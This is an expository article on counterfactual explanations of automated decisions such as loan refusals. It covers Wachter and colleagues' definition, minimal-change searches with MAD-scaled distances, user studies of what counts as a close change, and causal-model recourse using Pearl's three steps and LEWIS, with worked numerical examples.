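# Short counterfactual sentences as explanations of model outputs

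## What a counterfactual sentence says about a model's output

A counterfactual sentence explains a model's output by describing a different input that would have led to a different output. In the usual example, a bank runs a loan application through a model, refuses it, and tells the applicant: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." The sentence comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed that organisations give explanations of this form to anyone subject to an automated decision. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reported more than 100 published methods for computing such sentences.

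### The parts of the sentence

A model here is any procedure that takes in facts about a case, called features (income, age, savings), and returns a result, called its output. In the loan sentence, the changed condition is an income of £45,000 and the changed output is an offer. The sentence doesn't state the actual case, an income of £30,000 and a refusal, though "had been" implies that the actual income was different. Wachter and colleagues gave the actual case in a separate sentence just before, which attributed the refusal to the £30,000 income. The loan sentence also leaves out the assumption that nothing else about the applicant changes. Wachter and colleagues include this assumption in their general definition, in which the new output would have followed if some variables had taken new values and "all other variables had remained constant".

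Let f be the model, x the applicant's actual feature values, and x′ a second set of values. The sentence is true when f(x) is the output the applicant got, f(x′) is the output named in the sentence, and x′ matches x on every feature not mentioned in the sentence. Anyone who can run the model can check this by entering x′. Many choices of x′ would make a true sentence (an income of £60,000 presumably would too). Wachter and colleagues prefer one close to x, which raises the separate problem of how to measure closeness and find the smallest change.

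A counterfactual sentence can explain either a model's estimate or a decision based on that estimate. A lender may use a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and then decide whether to lend by comparing another figure, such as expected profit, with a threshold. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points out that a high estimated risk does not always lead to refusal, because the lender may accept a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. The loan sentence explains the decision. A sentence about how far a higher income would have lowered the estimated risk would explain the estimate instead, and the applicant could not tell from it whether she would have got the loan.

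### A claim about the model, not about the world

Wachter and colleagues adapted their form of explanation from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person S knows a proposition p only if S would not have believed p had p been false. Wachter and colleagues changed this condition to refer to another fact, q, so that S would not believe p if q were false. The fact q then explains why S believes p, whether or not q has any bearing on p. Their example is someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The believer would not trust the same person under a different star sign, so the star sign correctly explains the belief even though it has nothing to do with honesty.

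The loan sentence works the same way, with the model in place of S. It can be true even if income does not help predict who repays.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this causal. Stepin, Catalá and colleagues (2019), in *Paving the way towards counterfactual generation in argumentative conversational agents*, found no single definition of a counterfactual explanation in the literature. They compare the philosopher David Lewis's formula, on which one event would not have occurred without another, with the version of Wachter and colleagues, which they describe as free of causation. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use the word "cause", but only to say that the inputs cause the system's decision. They note that such causes are easier to establish than causes in nature because an analyst can change the input, run the system again and observe the result. The dispute seems to be mostly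 about the word, since both groups accept that changing the input changes the output and deny that this shows how income, employment and repayment affect one another outside the computer.

An applicant who takes the sentence as advice needs to know about the world outside the model. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes someone who raises his income by changing jobs, which resets his length of employment to zero. If the model also uses length of employment, the lender may refuse him again even though he now has the income that the sentence named. The sentence was still true of the model, because it described a person with a higher income and the same length of employment. Methods that compute the sentence from a causal model try to account for such side effects.

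### Because-sentences

The older and more familiar kind of explanation names a feature of the actual case as the reason for the output. Warren and colleagues compare it with the counterfactual kind in a study of a simulated app that judges whether people are over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The because-sentence reads "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units". In the counterfactual version, John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. Both sentences draw attention to how much John drank. A reader of the because-sentence learns that the drink contributed to the result, but not how much less John would have had to drink to be under the limit.

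Federal law in the United States has long required creditors who refuse a credit application to state specific reasons for the refusal, in practice no more than four. Barocas and colleagues contrast a typical reason, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", with its counterfactual counterpart, "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved". Official guidance doesn't require creditors to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

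A because-sentence can pick out different features from a counterfactual sentence, so it isn't just a vaguer version of one. The same guidance suggests two ways for a creditor to choose its reasons. It can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Neither method tests which changes would have reversed the decision. Both tend to find the applicant's worst features, while searching for a small change tends to find features on which the applicant only just fell short. Barocas and colleagues see a case for each approach. A rejected applicant may deserve to know what counted most against her even if she can't change it, and a counterfactual sentence may not mention it.

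### Feature weights

Another common explanation lists features with a number for the importance of each. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, computes these numbers by starting from default values and switching the features one at a time to their actual values. It records how much each switch changes the score and averages over the possible orders of switching, or over a sample of them when there are many features.

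Fernández-Loría and colleagues use small examples to show what such numbers leave out. In one, a system has three features, A, B and C, each with the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and it answers yes when the score A + B + 10AC + 10BC is at least 1. With all three present, the score is 22, and the averaging gives A and B a weight of 6 each and C a weight of 10. C therefore looks most important, but removing it leaves a score of 2, so the answer is still yes. Only removing both A and B changes the answer to no.

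An analyst can repair part of this by computing the weights for the yes-or-no decision instead of the score. C then drops to zero, as it should. The trouble is that a quite different system gets identical weights:

| Score | Weights for the decision (A, B, C) | Removals that turn yes into no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A + B + 10AC + 10BC | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A and B together |
| A × B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A alone, or B alone |

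The last column shows what would have changed the decision, which a reader cannot work out from the middle one. In the credit case, an applicant may learn that income and loan amount weighed most heavily but still not know whether changing either one, or even both, would have been enough.

Wachter and colleagues raise a related problem with methods such as LIME, which fit a simple model to the complicated one near a single case. In their one-variable example, a straight line fitted at the starting point predicts a score of −10 at an input of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. They also acknowledge that a counterfactual does not help a person who wants to know how the score behaves close to her own case. Fernández-Loría and colleagues likewise do not fault the weights themselves, because their inventors designed them to explain scores rather than decisions.

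### Three aims, and why the model can stay closed

Wachter and colleagues discussed the debate over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They thought it gave no binding right, and that much of the debate rested on the wrong assumption that explaining a decision means describing the system's inner workings. They instead identified three reasons a person might want an explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better decision in future.

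Their argument about understanding is largely about size. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three features, and it already had 941 weights. Networks in serious use have millions. No layperson could reason with a description of all those weights. A counterfactual sentence instead describes how the decision depends on a few facts outside the model, which the person already knows about, but it conveys only some of the rationale. They concede that such a sentence may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system functions, and that it does not supply the statistical evidence needed to test a system for racial bias.

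A counterfactual sentence can help a person contest a decision by showing her which record to check. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items of data about her, and her GDPR right to correct errors doesn't show her which items mattered. If she learns that a refusal depended on her income, she can check that one figure. However, a because-sentence would help her just as much. In the paper's own example, an applicant is told that low income led to the refusal, and she doesn't need an alternative figure to discover that the bank had her income wrong.

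The alternative figure matters for the third aim because an applicant who knows that £45,000 would have been enough can judge whether a coming pay rise makes it worth applying again. This holds only while the lender keeps using the same model, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could commit by contract to approving anyone who meets the stated condition within a set time.

Companies also had a reason to like the proposal, because one sentence reveals little about a model they may consider a trade secret.

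European law has since moved some way towards this position. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an automated assessment of a person's creditworthiness. According to the court's press release, an organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The court thus treated counterfactual information as one suitable way to meet the duty, but did not make it compulsory.

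### Why a contrast might suit readers

There is also a psychological argument. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller calls what happened the fact and the missing alternative the foil. One question can have several foils. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning. A foil also reduces how much the explainer has to say. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, the explainer can point to the six legs and leave out the wings and eyes. Some philosophers whom Miller cites think that not every why-question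 has a foil, because people also ask about plain facts out of curiosity.

The foil of a refused applicant is easy to guess, because she was hoping for the loan. The counterfactual sentence names that foil and also a different cause, which Miller keeps separate from the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) says that researchers often confuse contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, with counterfactual ones, which explore which small changes to the input would lead to another outcome. The loan sentence has elements of both, which may be why the confusion persists. It would not satisfy an applicant whose foil was her neighbour and who wanted to know why the bank refused her and accepted him.

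A further claim is that a counterfactual makes people think of both the imagined situation and the real one from the start, whereas a because-sentence brings to mind only the real one. Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019), in *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, tested the claim about counterfactuals by tracking eye movements. Spanish students heard sentences such as "if there had been oranges then there would have been pears" while looking at four pictures, including one of the two fruits and one of the same fruits crossed out. On average, their gaze moved towards both of these pictures within roughly half a second, but individual students differed. Of the 23 in the first experiment, 11 tended to look only at the fruit, as they did for an ordinary "if there are oranges" sentence. Seven tended to look at the crossed-out picture, and five at both. The 18 students in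 a second experiment divided in much the same way. The spoken sentence doesn't mention missing fruit, so students who looked at the crossed-out picture had worked out the real situation for themselves, but about half gave no sign of doing so.

Holding two situations in mind also takes effort. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people reflecting on an imagined bad event produced twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. Experiments have so far given mixed results on whether this effort helps readers understand a model better.

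### A constructed example

Real credit models have too many features to work through by hand, so an invented lender will do for the calculations. This lender uses two features, income and savings, both in thousands of pounds, and computes

score = income + 2 × savings.

The lender approves an application when the score reaches 80 and refuses it otherwise. An applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 12. Her score is 54, so the lender refuses the loan.

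## Finding the smallest change that alters the output

The applicant in the constructed example is 26 points short of approval. She could have reached the 80 points needed with 26 more in income, 13 more in savings, or a combination of the two. The standard method picks the change closest to her actual application. It uses no causal model, so it lets one feature change while the others stay fixed.

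### The search

Wachter and colleagues compute the new input x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the wanted output and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real input and the new one. The squared term is large while the model's output is far from y′, and the distance term grows as the input changes. The number λ sets how much a miss counts against a change. The program raises λ step by step, solving for x′ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. Training a neural network involves much the same calculation, except that the data stay fixed and the program adjusts the network's weights. An ordinary training algorithm can therefore do the search.

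If λ is small, the change that minimises the loss misses the target. Suppose the lender's program changes only income, by an amount a, and counts every 10 of income as one unit of distance. It then minimises λ(26 − a)² + a/10, which is smallest at a = 26 − 1/(20λ). With λ = 0.01, income rises by 21 and the score is 75, which is still a refusal. With λ = 1, income rises by 25.95. Raising λ shrinks the shortfall but never removes it, so a program that explains yes-or-no decisions has to increase the change slightly to cross the threshold and run the model again before printing a sentence.

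When the model is complicated, the search can also get stuck at a solution that is better than any nearby but worse than one further away. So Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

### The distance

Income and savings vary by different amounts, so adding up raw changes makes little sense. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people usually differ on it:

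d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

To get the MAD, the program finds the feature's median, takes each person's distance from it, and finds the median of those distances. If five past applicants had incomes of 20, 25, 35, 45 and 60, the median is 35, the distances are 15, 10, 0, 10 and 25, and the MAD is 10. If their savings were 3, 8, 12, 16 and 40, the MAD is 4. Changing the 40 to 400 would leave the MAD at 4 but greatly increase the standard deviation, which is why the MAD is the better measure when a few values are extreme.

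With these values, raising income by 26 is a distance of 2.6 and raising savings by 13 is a distance of 3.25. The closest change is therefore the one in income, although savings would have won on the raw figures. Squaring the changes gives a third answer:

| Distance | Closest approved application | Condition in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute changes, unscaled | Income 30, savings 25 | "If your savings had been £25,000" |
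| Absolute changes divided by the MAD | Income 56, savings 12 | "If your income had been £56,000" |
| Changes divided by the MAD, then squared | Income 45.9, savings 17.1 | "If your income had been £45,900 and your savings £17,100" |

Minimising the sum of absolute changes gives short sentences because each further pound of change in a feature adds as much distance as the last. Changing the score by one point adds 0.1 units of distance through income and 0.125 through savings, so changing income alone gives the smallest total. Under the squared distance, the first few pounds of change in any feature add almost nothing, so the smallest total comes from changing every feature a little. A model with thirty features could then produce a sentence with thirty conditions. Where the model is not a simple sum, minimising the absolute distance may still change more than one feature. Wachter and colleagues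 also tried the absolute distance on a network that predicts diabetes risk from eight features. Of the three sentences they print, two change only the insulin level and one changes insulin and glucose.

The sentence the applicant receives therefore depends on the choice of distance. It also depends on the other applicants' savings. If the MAD of savings had been 6, the savings change would have had a distance of about 2.2, and the sentence would have been about her savings, even with the same model and the same refusal.

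Wachter and colleagues offered their distance only as a sensible first choice, and no single measure has become standard since. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists many in use and finds that the choice affects results significantly. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) keeps the MAD as one possible source of weights but measures closeness by the angle between the two inputs. If the scales start at zero and an applicant's income and savings both rise by half, this measure puts the distance between her old and new inputs at zero, even though the lender would now approve her. Only the method's other terms, such as a count of changed features, can capture the difference.

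### The law-school example

The law-school network shows how a poor distance measure affects counterfactuals for real data. It predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score, with 0 as the average prediction. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for each of five students to get a prediction of 0.

The first search used the plain squared distance. The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and returned values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. Capping the values between 0 and 1 would still have allowed fractions, so a second version ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. This fixed the values for race, but some grade averages still made no sense. One student's went from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's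 from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade averages span a much narrower range than test scores, so even large changes in them added little to the distance.

Dividing by the standard deviation brought the grades back into a normal range. Switching to absolute changes divided by the MAD then left the grades entirely alone:

| Student | Race | Predicted score | LSAT | Change in the final sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
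| 1 | White | 0.17 | 39.0 | LSAT 34.0 |
| 2 | White | 0.54 | 48.0 | LSAT 32.4 |
| 3 | Black | −0.77 | 28.0 | LSAT 33.5 and white |
| 4 | Black | −0.83 | 28.5 | LSAT 35.8 and white |
| 5 | White | −0.57 | 18.3 | LSAT 34.9 |

The first student's sentence reads "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". The sentences for the third and fourth students also change their race. Changing race adds to the distance, so the search would not have changed it if it made no difference to the prediction. The network therefore treated these two students differently because they were black. The other three sentences show only that the smallest change leading to an average score did not involve race, which may still have affected the white students' predictions. The third student also can't tell from her sentence how much of the gap between her predicted score and the average came from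 her race and how much from her LSAT score.

Methods of this kind still have trouble with fractional categories, such as half a master's degree, an example from *T-COL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *T-COL* avoids them by building each counterfactual from values copied from the applicant and from real cases that got the wanted output.

### Closeness as people judge it

Under the MAD, a change counts as small when people commonly differ by that much. But income can vary widely across a population and still be hard for any one person to raise. Researchers have only recently checked whether people prefer the changes that these formulas rank as closest.

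Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Each entered a personal profile, received a refusal, and rated five suggested sets of changes at varying distances from the profile. Distance did not correlate with whether participants accepted a suggestion. Their willingness to act on one was highest at the smallest distance and flat beyond it. However, the suggestions were rather odd because they involved factors that were not part of the hidden rule, such as job rank, English test score and LinkedIn use. The rule refused every loan above a quarter of annual income, but the researchers left income out of the profiles so that it would not dominate.

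*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) repeated the exercise with AI models in place of participants and kept only suggestions that reversed a fitted model's decision. For GPT-5 mini, closeness and willingness to act had a rank correlation of 0.50. This result is much more favourable to distance, but it describes simulated applicants.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, distance and the number of changed features each had a negligible correlation with the ratings (below 0.1 in size). The correlations were moderate to strong and negative for the mushroom data, mostly positive for the obesity data, and unclear for the heart data. Liedeker and colleagues take the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But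 they describe a rating scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so the negative correlations would suggest the opposite preference unless they reversed the scale before the analysis. The participants were also judging other people's cases and had no change of their own to make.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct test of whether another measure improves on plain distance (absolute changes divided by each feature's range). In a pilot, 20 online workers imagined being refused credit and chose between two ways to get approved. One was closer by plain distance, and the other was closer when features were weighted by how hard the researchers thought each was to change. Participants chose the option closer by plain distance in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% expected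 from guessing. The researchers consider this a poor result for plain distance, but their own weights did worse because they were fixed and did not allow for some preferences participants described in their comments. One participant, for instance, would rather have moved from a private to a government job than borrow less.

Their main study therefore estimated separate weights for each person, using a method from Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, which had so far run only in simulation. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a series of choices between pairs into a strength for each item. In its usual form, the probability that a person would rather change feature i than feature j is

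e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

and the cost of changing feature i is −β_i. Adding the same number to every β leaves the probabilities as they were, so the choices settle the differences between costs but not their overall level, which has to come from a further assumption.

Forty-one people completed two interviews of about an hour each. Choudhury and colleagues used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate each person's weights. In the second, they offered each person 15 pairs in which one option was closer by plain distance and the other was closer by that person's weights. Participants chose the option closer by their own weights 80.2% of the time on average, and only two of the 41 chose it in fewer than half of the pairs.

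The interviewers also made a preferred change larger and larger until the participant rejected it. One participant could not imagine income rising by more than 20% without a new job, and another ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the figures had no effect on preferences, as participants chose round numbers 50.6% of the time.

Choudhury and colleagues combine the two findings in a rule that discards any option exceeding one of the person's limits, then picks the closest remaining option by her own weights. If the loan applicant could raise her income by at most 20%, the rule would discard the £56,000 sentence and might pick the savings sentence instead. Both options were within the person's limits in only 32 of 369 scenarios, and the rule correctly predicted the choice in 27 of those. The scenarios also came from the same study that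 had suggested the rule, so Choudhury and colleagues warn of overfitting. The evidence for personal weights is stronger than for the complete rule, but it too comes from a small group, recruited partly through student mailing lists, who responded to imaginary refusals.

A lender is unlikely to interview each refused applicant for an hour. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, compared several ways of estimating costs. They found the Bradley–Terry methods best, but only after large language models had supplied extra comparisons in place of people. These extra comparisons make the approach practical, but they replace some of the applicant's judgements with a model's guesses.

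### Several sentences, and features that may not change

If the lender does not know which change the applicant would find easier, it can give her both the income sentence and the savings sentence and let her choose. Wachter and colleagues' method can produce such a set with little extra work, because searches from different random starting points can end in different solutions. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) instead selects the options together so that at least one is likely to be easy for the person, whatever her preferences. Annotators acting as 100 simulated people preferred its suggestions in 57% of cases and those of an older method in 25%. Longer sets take longer to read, and whoever picks the sentences has some freedom to steer the reader.

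Someone must also specify which features the program may change. Age can only go up, and advice to change one's birthplace is useless. Tominaga and colleagues, for example, allowed education and years of service to rise but not fall. Such limits suit an applicant who wants advice, but they can hide evidence an auditor needs. If Wachter and colleagues had kept race fixed in the law-school example, the sentences for the two black students would have mentioned only their test scores and left out the evidence of unequal treatment.

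Wachter and colleagues argue that the side effects of a change can be ignored when people are checking their records, because a clerk's error in one entry does not alter the rest.

### A point or a region

The formula returns one point, such as an income of exactly £56,000. A region-based counterfactual instead gives a range for each feature: "If your income had been between £56,000 and £70,000 and your savings between £12,000 and £20,000, you would have got the loan." The lender's score rises with both features, so a program can verify the whole region by checking its lowest corner, which scores exactly 80. Verifying a region is harder for more complicated models.

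*Counterfactual Explanation Analytics* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) presents FACET, a system that does this work in advance. It analyses the model, generates many box-shaped regions in which the output is always the wanted one, and stores them in an index. It favours large boxes with realistic combinations of values. An applicant who asks for an explanation can lock features, set the lowest and highest values she would accept, rank the features by difficulty and set a minimum width. FACET then searches the index for the nearest boxes that fit. In the demonstration, an applicant whose co-applicant earns nothing learns that a co-applicant income of $1,752 to $2,322 would bring approval. The upper figure is the edge of the box, and the model may also approve higher incomes.

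*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) searches directly for a region in which every point reverses the prediction. *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) returns ranges that change the output with at least a stated probability. This weaker guarantee can allow a wider range, but the explanation must then include "probably". A region mainly helps someone who cannot hit an exact figure. User studies have tested whether readers understand a region better than a single point.

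### Whether the output must change

A search can fail to find a change that works, or find one much larger than necessary. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, measured both problems on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. DiCE, a widely used method that samples possible changes, found no valid counterfactual for up to 16.6% of cases, depending on the data set. When it succeeded, its changes were on average up to 4.8 times as large as the smallest possible. A larger change than necessary still gives a true sentence. If the search doubled the required rise, for example, the loan applicant would be told that an income of £82,000 would have been enough, which might well stop her from trying.

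Khouna and colleagues avoid both faults by using the structure of the model. A forest divides the space of inputs into boxes, each with a single output. Their program extracts the boxes once, then finds the nearest one with the desired output and moves the applicant to the closest point in that box. It skips any group of boxes that lies entirely further away than the nearest match found so far, so it can prove that nothing closer exists. On one medical data set, preparation took about eight minutes and generating 1,000 explanations took another 32 seconds, compared with almost 12 hours for an earlier exact method. Because the approach depends on the boxes, it does not carry over directly to neural networks.

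Even an exact search guarantees the new output only if all other features stay the same. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes this weak guarantee from a strong one, under which the change alters the output whatever values the other features take. "If your income had been £56,000" meets only the weak standard, because an applicant with that income and no savings would still fail. An income of £80,000 would meet the strong standard, but at a distance of 5.0 instead of 2.6.

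A strong sentence does not always exist. For example, suppose a model answers yes when exactly one of two switches is on, and both are currently off. Turning on the first switch changes the answer to yes only if the second stays off. Amgoud and Cooper prove more generally that no method can always return an explanation that names only changed values and also gives the strong guarantee. They show that all distance-based methods belong to a type they call "credulous", which gives only the weak guarantee.

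They think it is better, where possible, to give people sentences of the form "if it had not been hot, the decision would have been different", which cover every alternative value at once. They base this on general findings that people like short explanations, and did not test it on readers. This form is also of little use to the loan applicant, because "if your income had not been £30,000" includes an income of £31,000, which would not have helped her.

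The lender may also replace its model before she applies again. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) looks for the smallest change that would still work after any shift in the model up to a chosen size. If the pass mark might rise from 80 to 85, the applicant would need an income of £61,000 to be sure of passing, which is £5,000 more than the current mark requires.

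## Computing the sentence from a causal model

The closest approved application gives the applicant an income of £56,000 but leaves her savings at £12,000. Someone who earned £26,000 more would probably have saved some of it. A program can allow for this only if it has a causal model of how income affects savings, and the lender's formula doesn't include one.

### The lender's formula as one equation among several

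A structural causal model supplies that account. It is a set of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable from its direct causes and from background factors that nobody has recorded. Suppose that savings, in thousands of pounds, follow the equation

savings = 0.5 × income − 5 + background.

Each extra £1,000 of income then adds £500 to savings. The background term covers everything else that makes one person save more than another on the same income, such as a low rent or an inheritance. No other variable in the model affects income, so the equation for income has only a background term. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a causal diagram, which shows what affects what but not by how much.

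The lender's decision is another variable in the same causal model. Its equation is the lender's rule, which adds income to twice the savings and approves if the total is at least 80. This is the only equation the lender knows for certain. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, stress that a model's prediction is always an effect of its features, whereas the outcome it predicts may cause them. For example, an illness causes symptoms, but a diagnostic program produces its diagnosis from the recorded symptoms, so editing the record can change the diagnosis without changing the illness.

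### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard way to answer a counterfactual question with such equations:

1. Infer the background factors from what actually happened.
2. Replace the equation for the changed variable with its new value. This is the intervention.
3. Recompute everything downstream, using the same background factors.

Balke and Pearl (1995), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, illustrate the steps with a firing squad. Bob, one of several riflemen, fires if and only if the captain gives the signal. The prisoner dies if the captain gives the signal or Bob fires, because the other riflemen also obey the captain. Bob fired and the prisoner died, and the question is whether the prisoner would have lived if Bob had not fired. The first step infers that the captain gave the signal. The second replaces Bob's equation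 with "Bob does not fire". In the third, the captain still gives the signal and the other riflemen still shoot, so the prisoner still dies. If the second step had left Bob's equation in place, his not firing would have implied that the captain never gave the signal, and the prisoner would have lived.

The first step doesn't always have a single answer. In a second version of the story, the captain signals for the prisoner's release, but the prisoner dies. Either Bob fired by accident or the prisoner died of fright. If Bob had not fired, the prisoner would have lived in the first case but still died in the second, so whether the counterfactual is true depends on which of the two was more likely.

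### Two sentences about income

The savings equation predicts savings of 10 for someone with the applicant's income of 30. She has 12, so her background term is 2. The program keeps this term fixed and tries higher incomes. At an income of 43, her savings are 21.5 − 5 + 2 = 18.5 and her score is 43 + 37 = 80, which is just enough. Each extra £1,000 of income would add one point if her savings stayed fixed, but here it adds two because it also raises her savings by £500, which the lender counts double. She therefore needs a rise of £13,000 instead of £26,000.

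The two calculations give two sentences:

- "If your income had been £56,000 and your savings had still been £12,000, you would have been offered the loan."
- "If your income had been £43,000, your savings would have been £18,500 and you would have been offered the loan."

The first sentence is about the lender's rule. It gives the income that would have been enough on an otherwise identical application, which is what an applicant needs if she suspects that the bank has her income wrong. The second is about her life and describes what would have happened if she had earned more. Both are true, but the short form, "If your income had been £43,000, you would have been offered the loan", is true only on the second reading, because an income of 43 with savings still at 12 scores 67.

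The inferred background term makes the second sentence specific to her. A typical saver, with a background term of 0, would need an income of 45. A program that skipped the first step would use the typical saver's equation for everyone and overstate the income this applicant needed by £2,000.

An ordinary search for the closest change would not have produced the second sentence. By the earlier distance formula, the application with an income of 56 and unchanged savings is 2.6 away from hers. The one with an income of 43 and savings of 18.5 is about 2.9 away, because the formula counts the growth in savings as a further change. But given the savings equation, that growth would take no extra effort from her.

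Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore propose a different search. It looks for the cheapest set of actions that changes the decision once their effects have worked through the causal model:

min over actions A: cost(A), subject to f(x_A) = y′

Here x_A is the person's set of features after the three steps, and y′ is the wanted output, as before. In the paper's example, a lender adds a person's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of only $200,000. If the balance stayed fixed, the salary would have to reach $100,000. If people save 30% of their salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance.

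Side effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team that wants to increase its rice yield and learns from a counterfactual explanation that planting at a higher altitude would do so. But moving up 100 metres might also lower the temperature by about 1°C, which might leave the predicted yield unchanged.

They prove that acting on a closest-change explanation produces exactly the features it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. The applicant's savings sentence meets this condition because raising her savings to 25 leaves her income at 30, so both methods give the same sentence. The £56,000 sentence doesn't meet it, because raising her income also raises her savings. To end up with the features it describes, she would have to earn more and also stop her savings from growing. If she let them grow, they would reach 25 and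 her score would be 106, far above what she needed.

### Whether a causal model is needed

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, arguing that an accurate one is hard to build and hard for the public to interpret. For their diabetes network, someone would have to work out how age, body mass index and the number of pregnancies depend on one another, then explain this to a patient for whom it may be irrelevant. They accept that a causal model might help experts, such as a doctor choosing the treatment that would move a patient out of a risk group. They wanted to show how much an explanation can do with few assumptions.

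The main reply is that changing one feature in isolation may not correspond to any action a person can take. Barocas and colleagues point out that "increase your income" could mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working longer hours. A new job resets the length of employment, while waiting for a raise increases it, so an applicant who waits may need a smaller rise in income than the explanation states. If six more months in the job would also bring approval, she has no need to work herself to exhaustion over those months to earn a raise.

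This reply also creates a problem for causal models, because a rise in income has different side effects depending on how it happens. A single equation that computes length of employment from income can't cover both the new job and the raise. The model would need variables for the actions themselves, which a lender is unlikely to have in its records.

A mistaken causal model may be worse than none. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that it can lead to recommendations that take more effort than necessary or don't work. Suppose the applicant actually saves only 20p of each extra pound. An income of 43 would then bring her savings to 14.6 and her score to 72.2, and the lender would refuse her again. The £56,000 sentence would still have been safe but demanding advice, because her savings would not have fallen. In the job-change example, by contrast, ignoring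 the side effect gets the applicant refused. A lender that knows only whether the side effects help or hurt can still tell whether its simpler sentence is too cautious or too optimistic.

One remedy is to estimate the average effect of the same action on people like the applicant, rather than what would have happened to her. This doesn't require her background term or the exact equations, but it also doesn't guarantee that the action would get her a loan.

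Wachter and colleagues have the better argument when an applicant wants to check her records or learn how the lender's rule works. Their argument is much weaker for their third aim, helping people get a different decision in future, because the result then depends on what else changes when the applicant acts.

### LEWIS: a sentence with a probability in it

A lender may know which features affect which without knowing the equations that relate them. In that case, the lender can use LEWIS, a system that works from a causal diagram and a record of past decisions. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, give LEWIS a sentence template with slots for the person's actual feature value and decision, a different value, the opposite decision, and the probability that the different value would have led to that decision.

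In the LEWIS loan example, the algorithm refused Maeve a loan. LEWIS calculates a 28% probability that the algorithm would have approved it if the loan had been for furniture. The algorithm approved Irrfan's loan, but LEWIS calculates a 53% probability that it would have refused if Irrfan's credit history had been worse.

Maeve's figure is a sufficiency score and Irrfan's is a necessity score. Let x be the more favourable value of a feature X, x′ the less favourable one, and k whatever else the program takes into account about the person:

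sufficiency = Pr(approval if X were set to x | X = x′, refusal, k)

necessity = Pr(refusal if X were set to x′ | X = x, approval, k)

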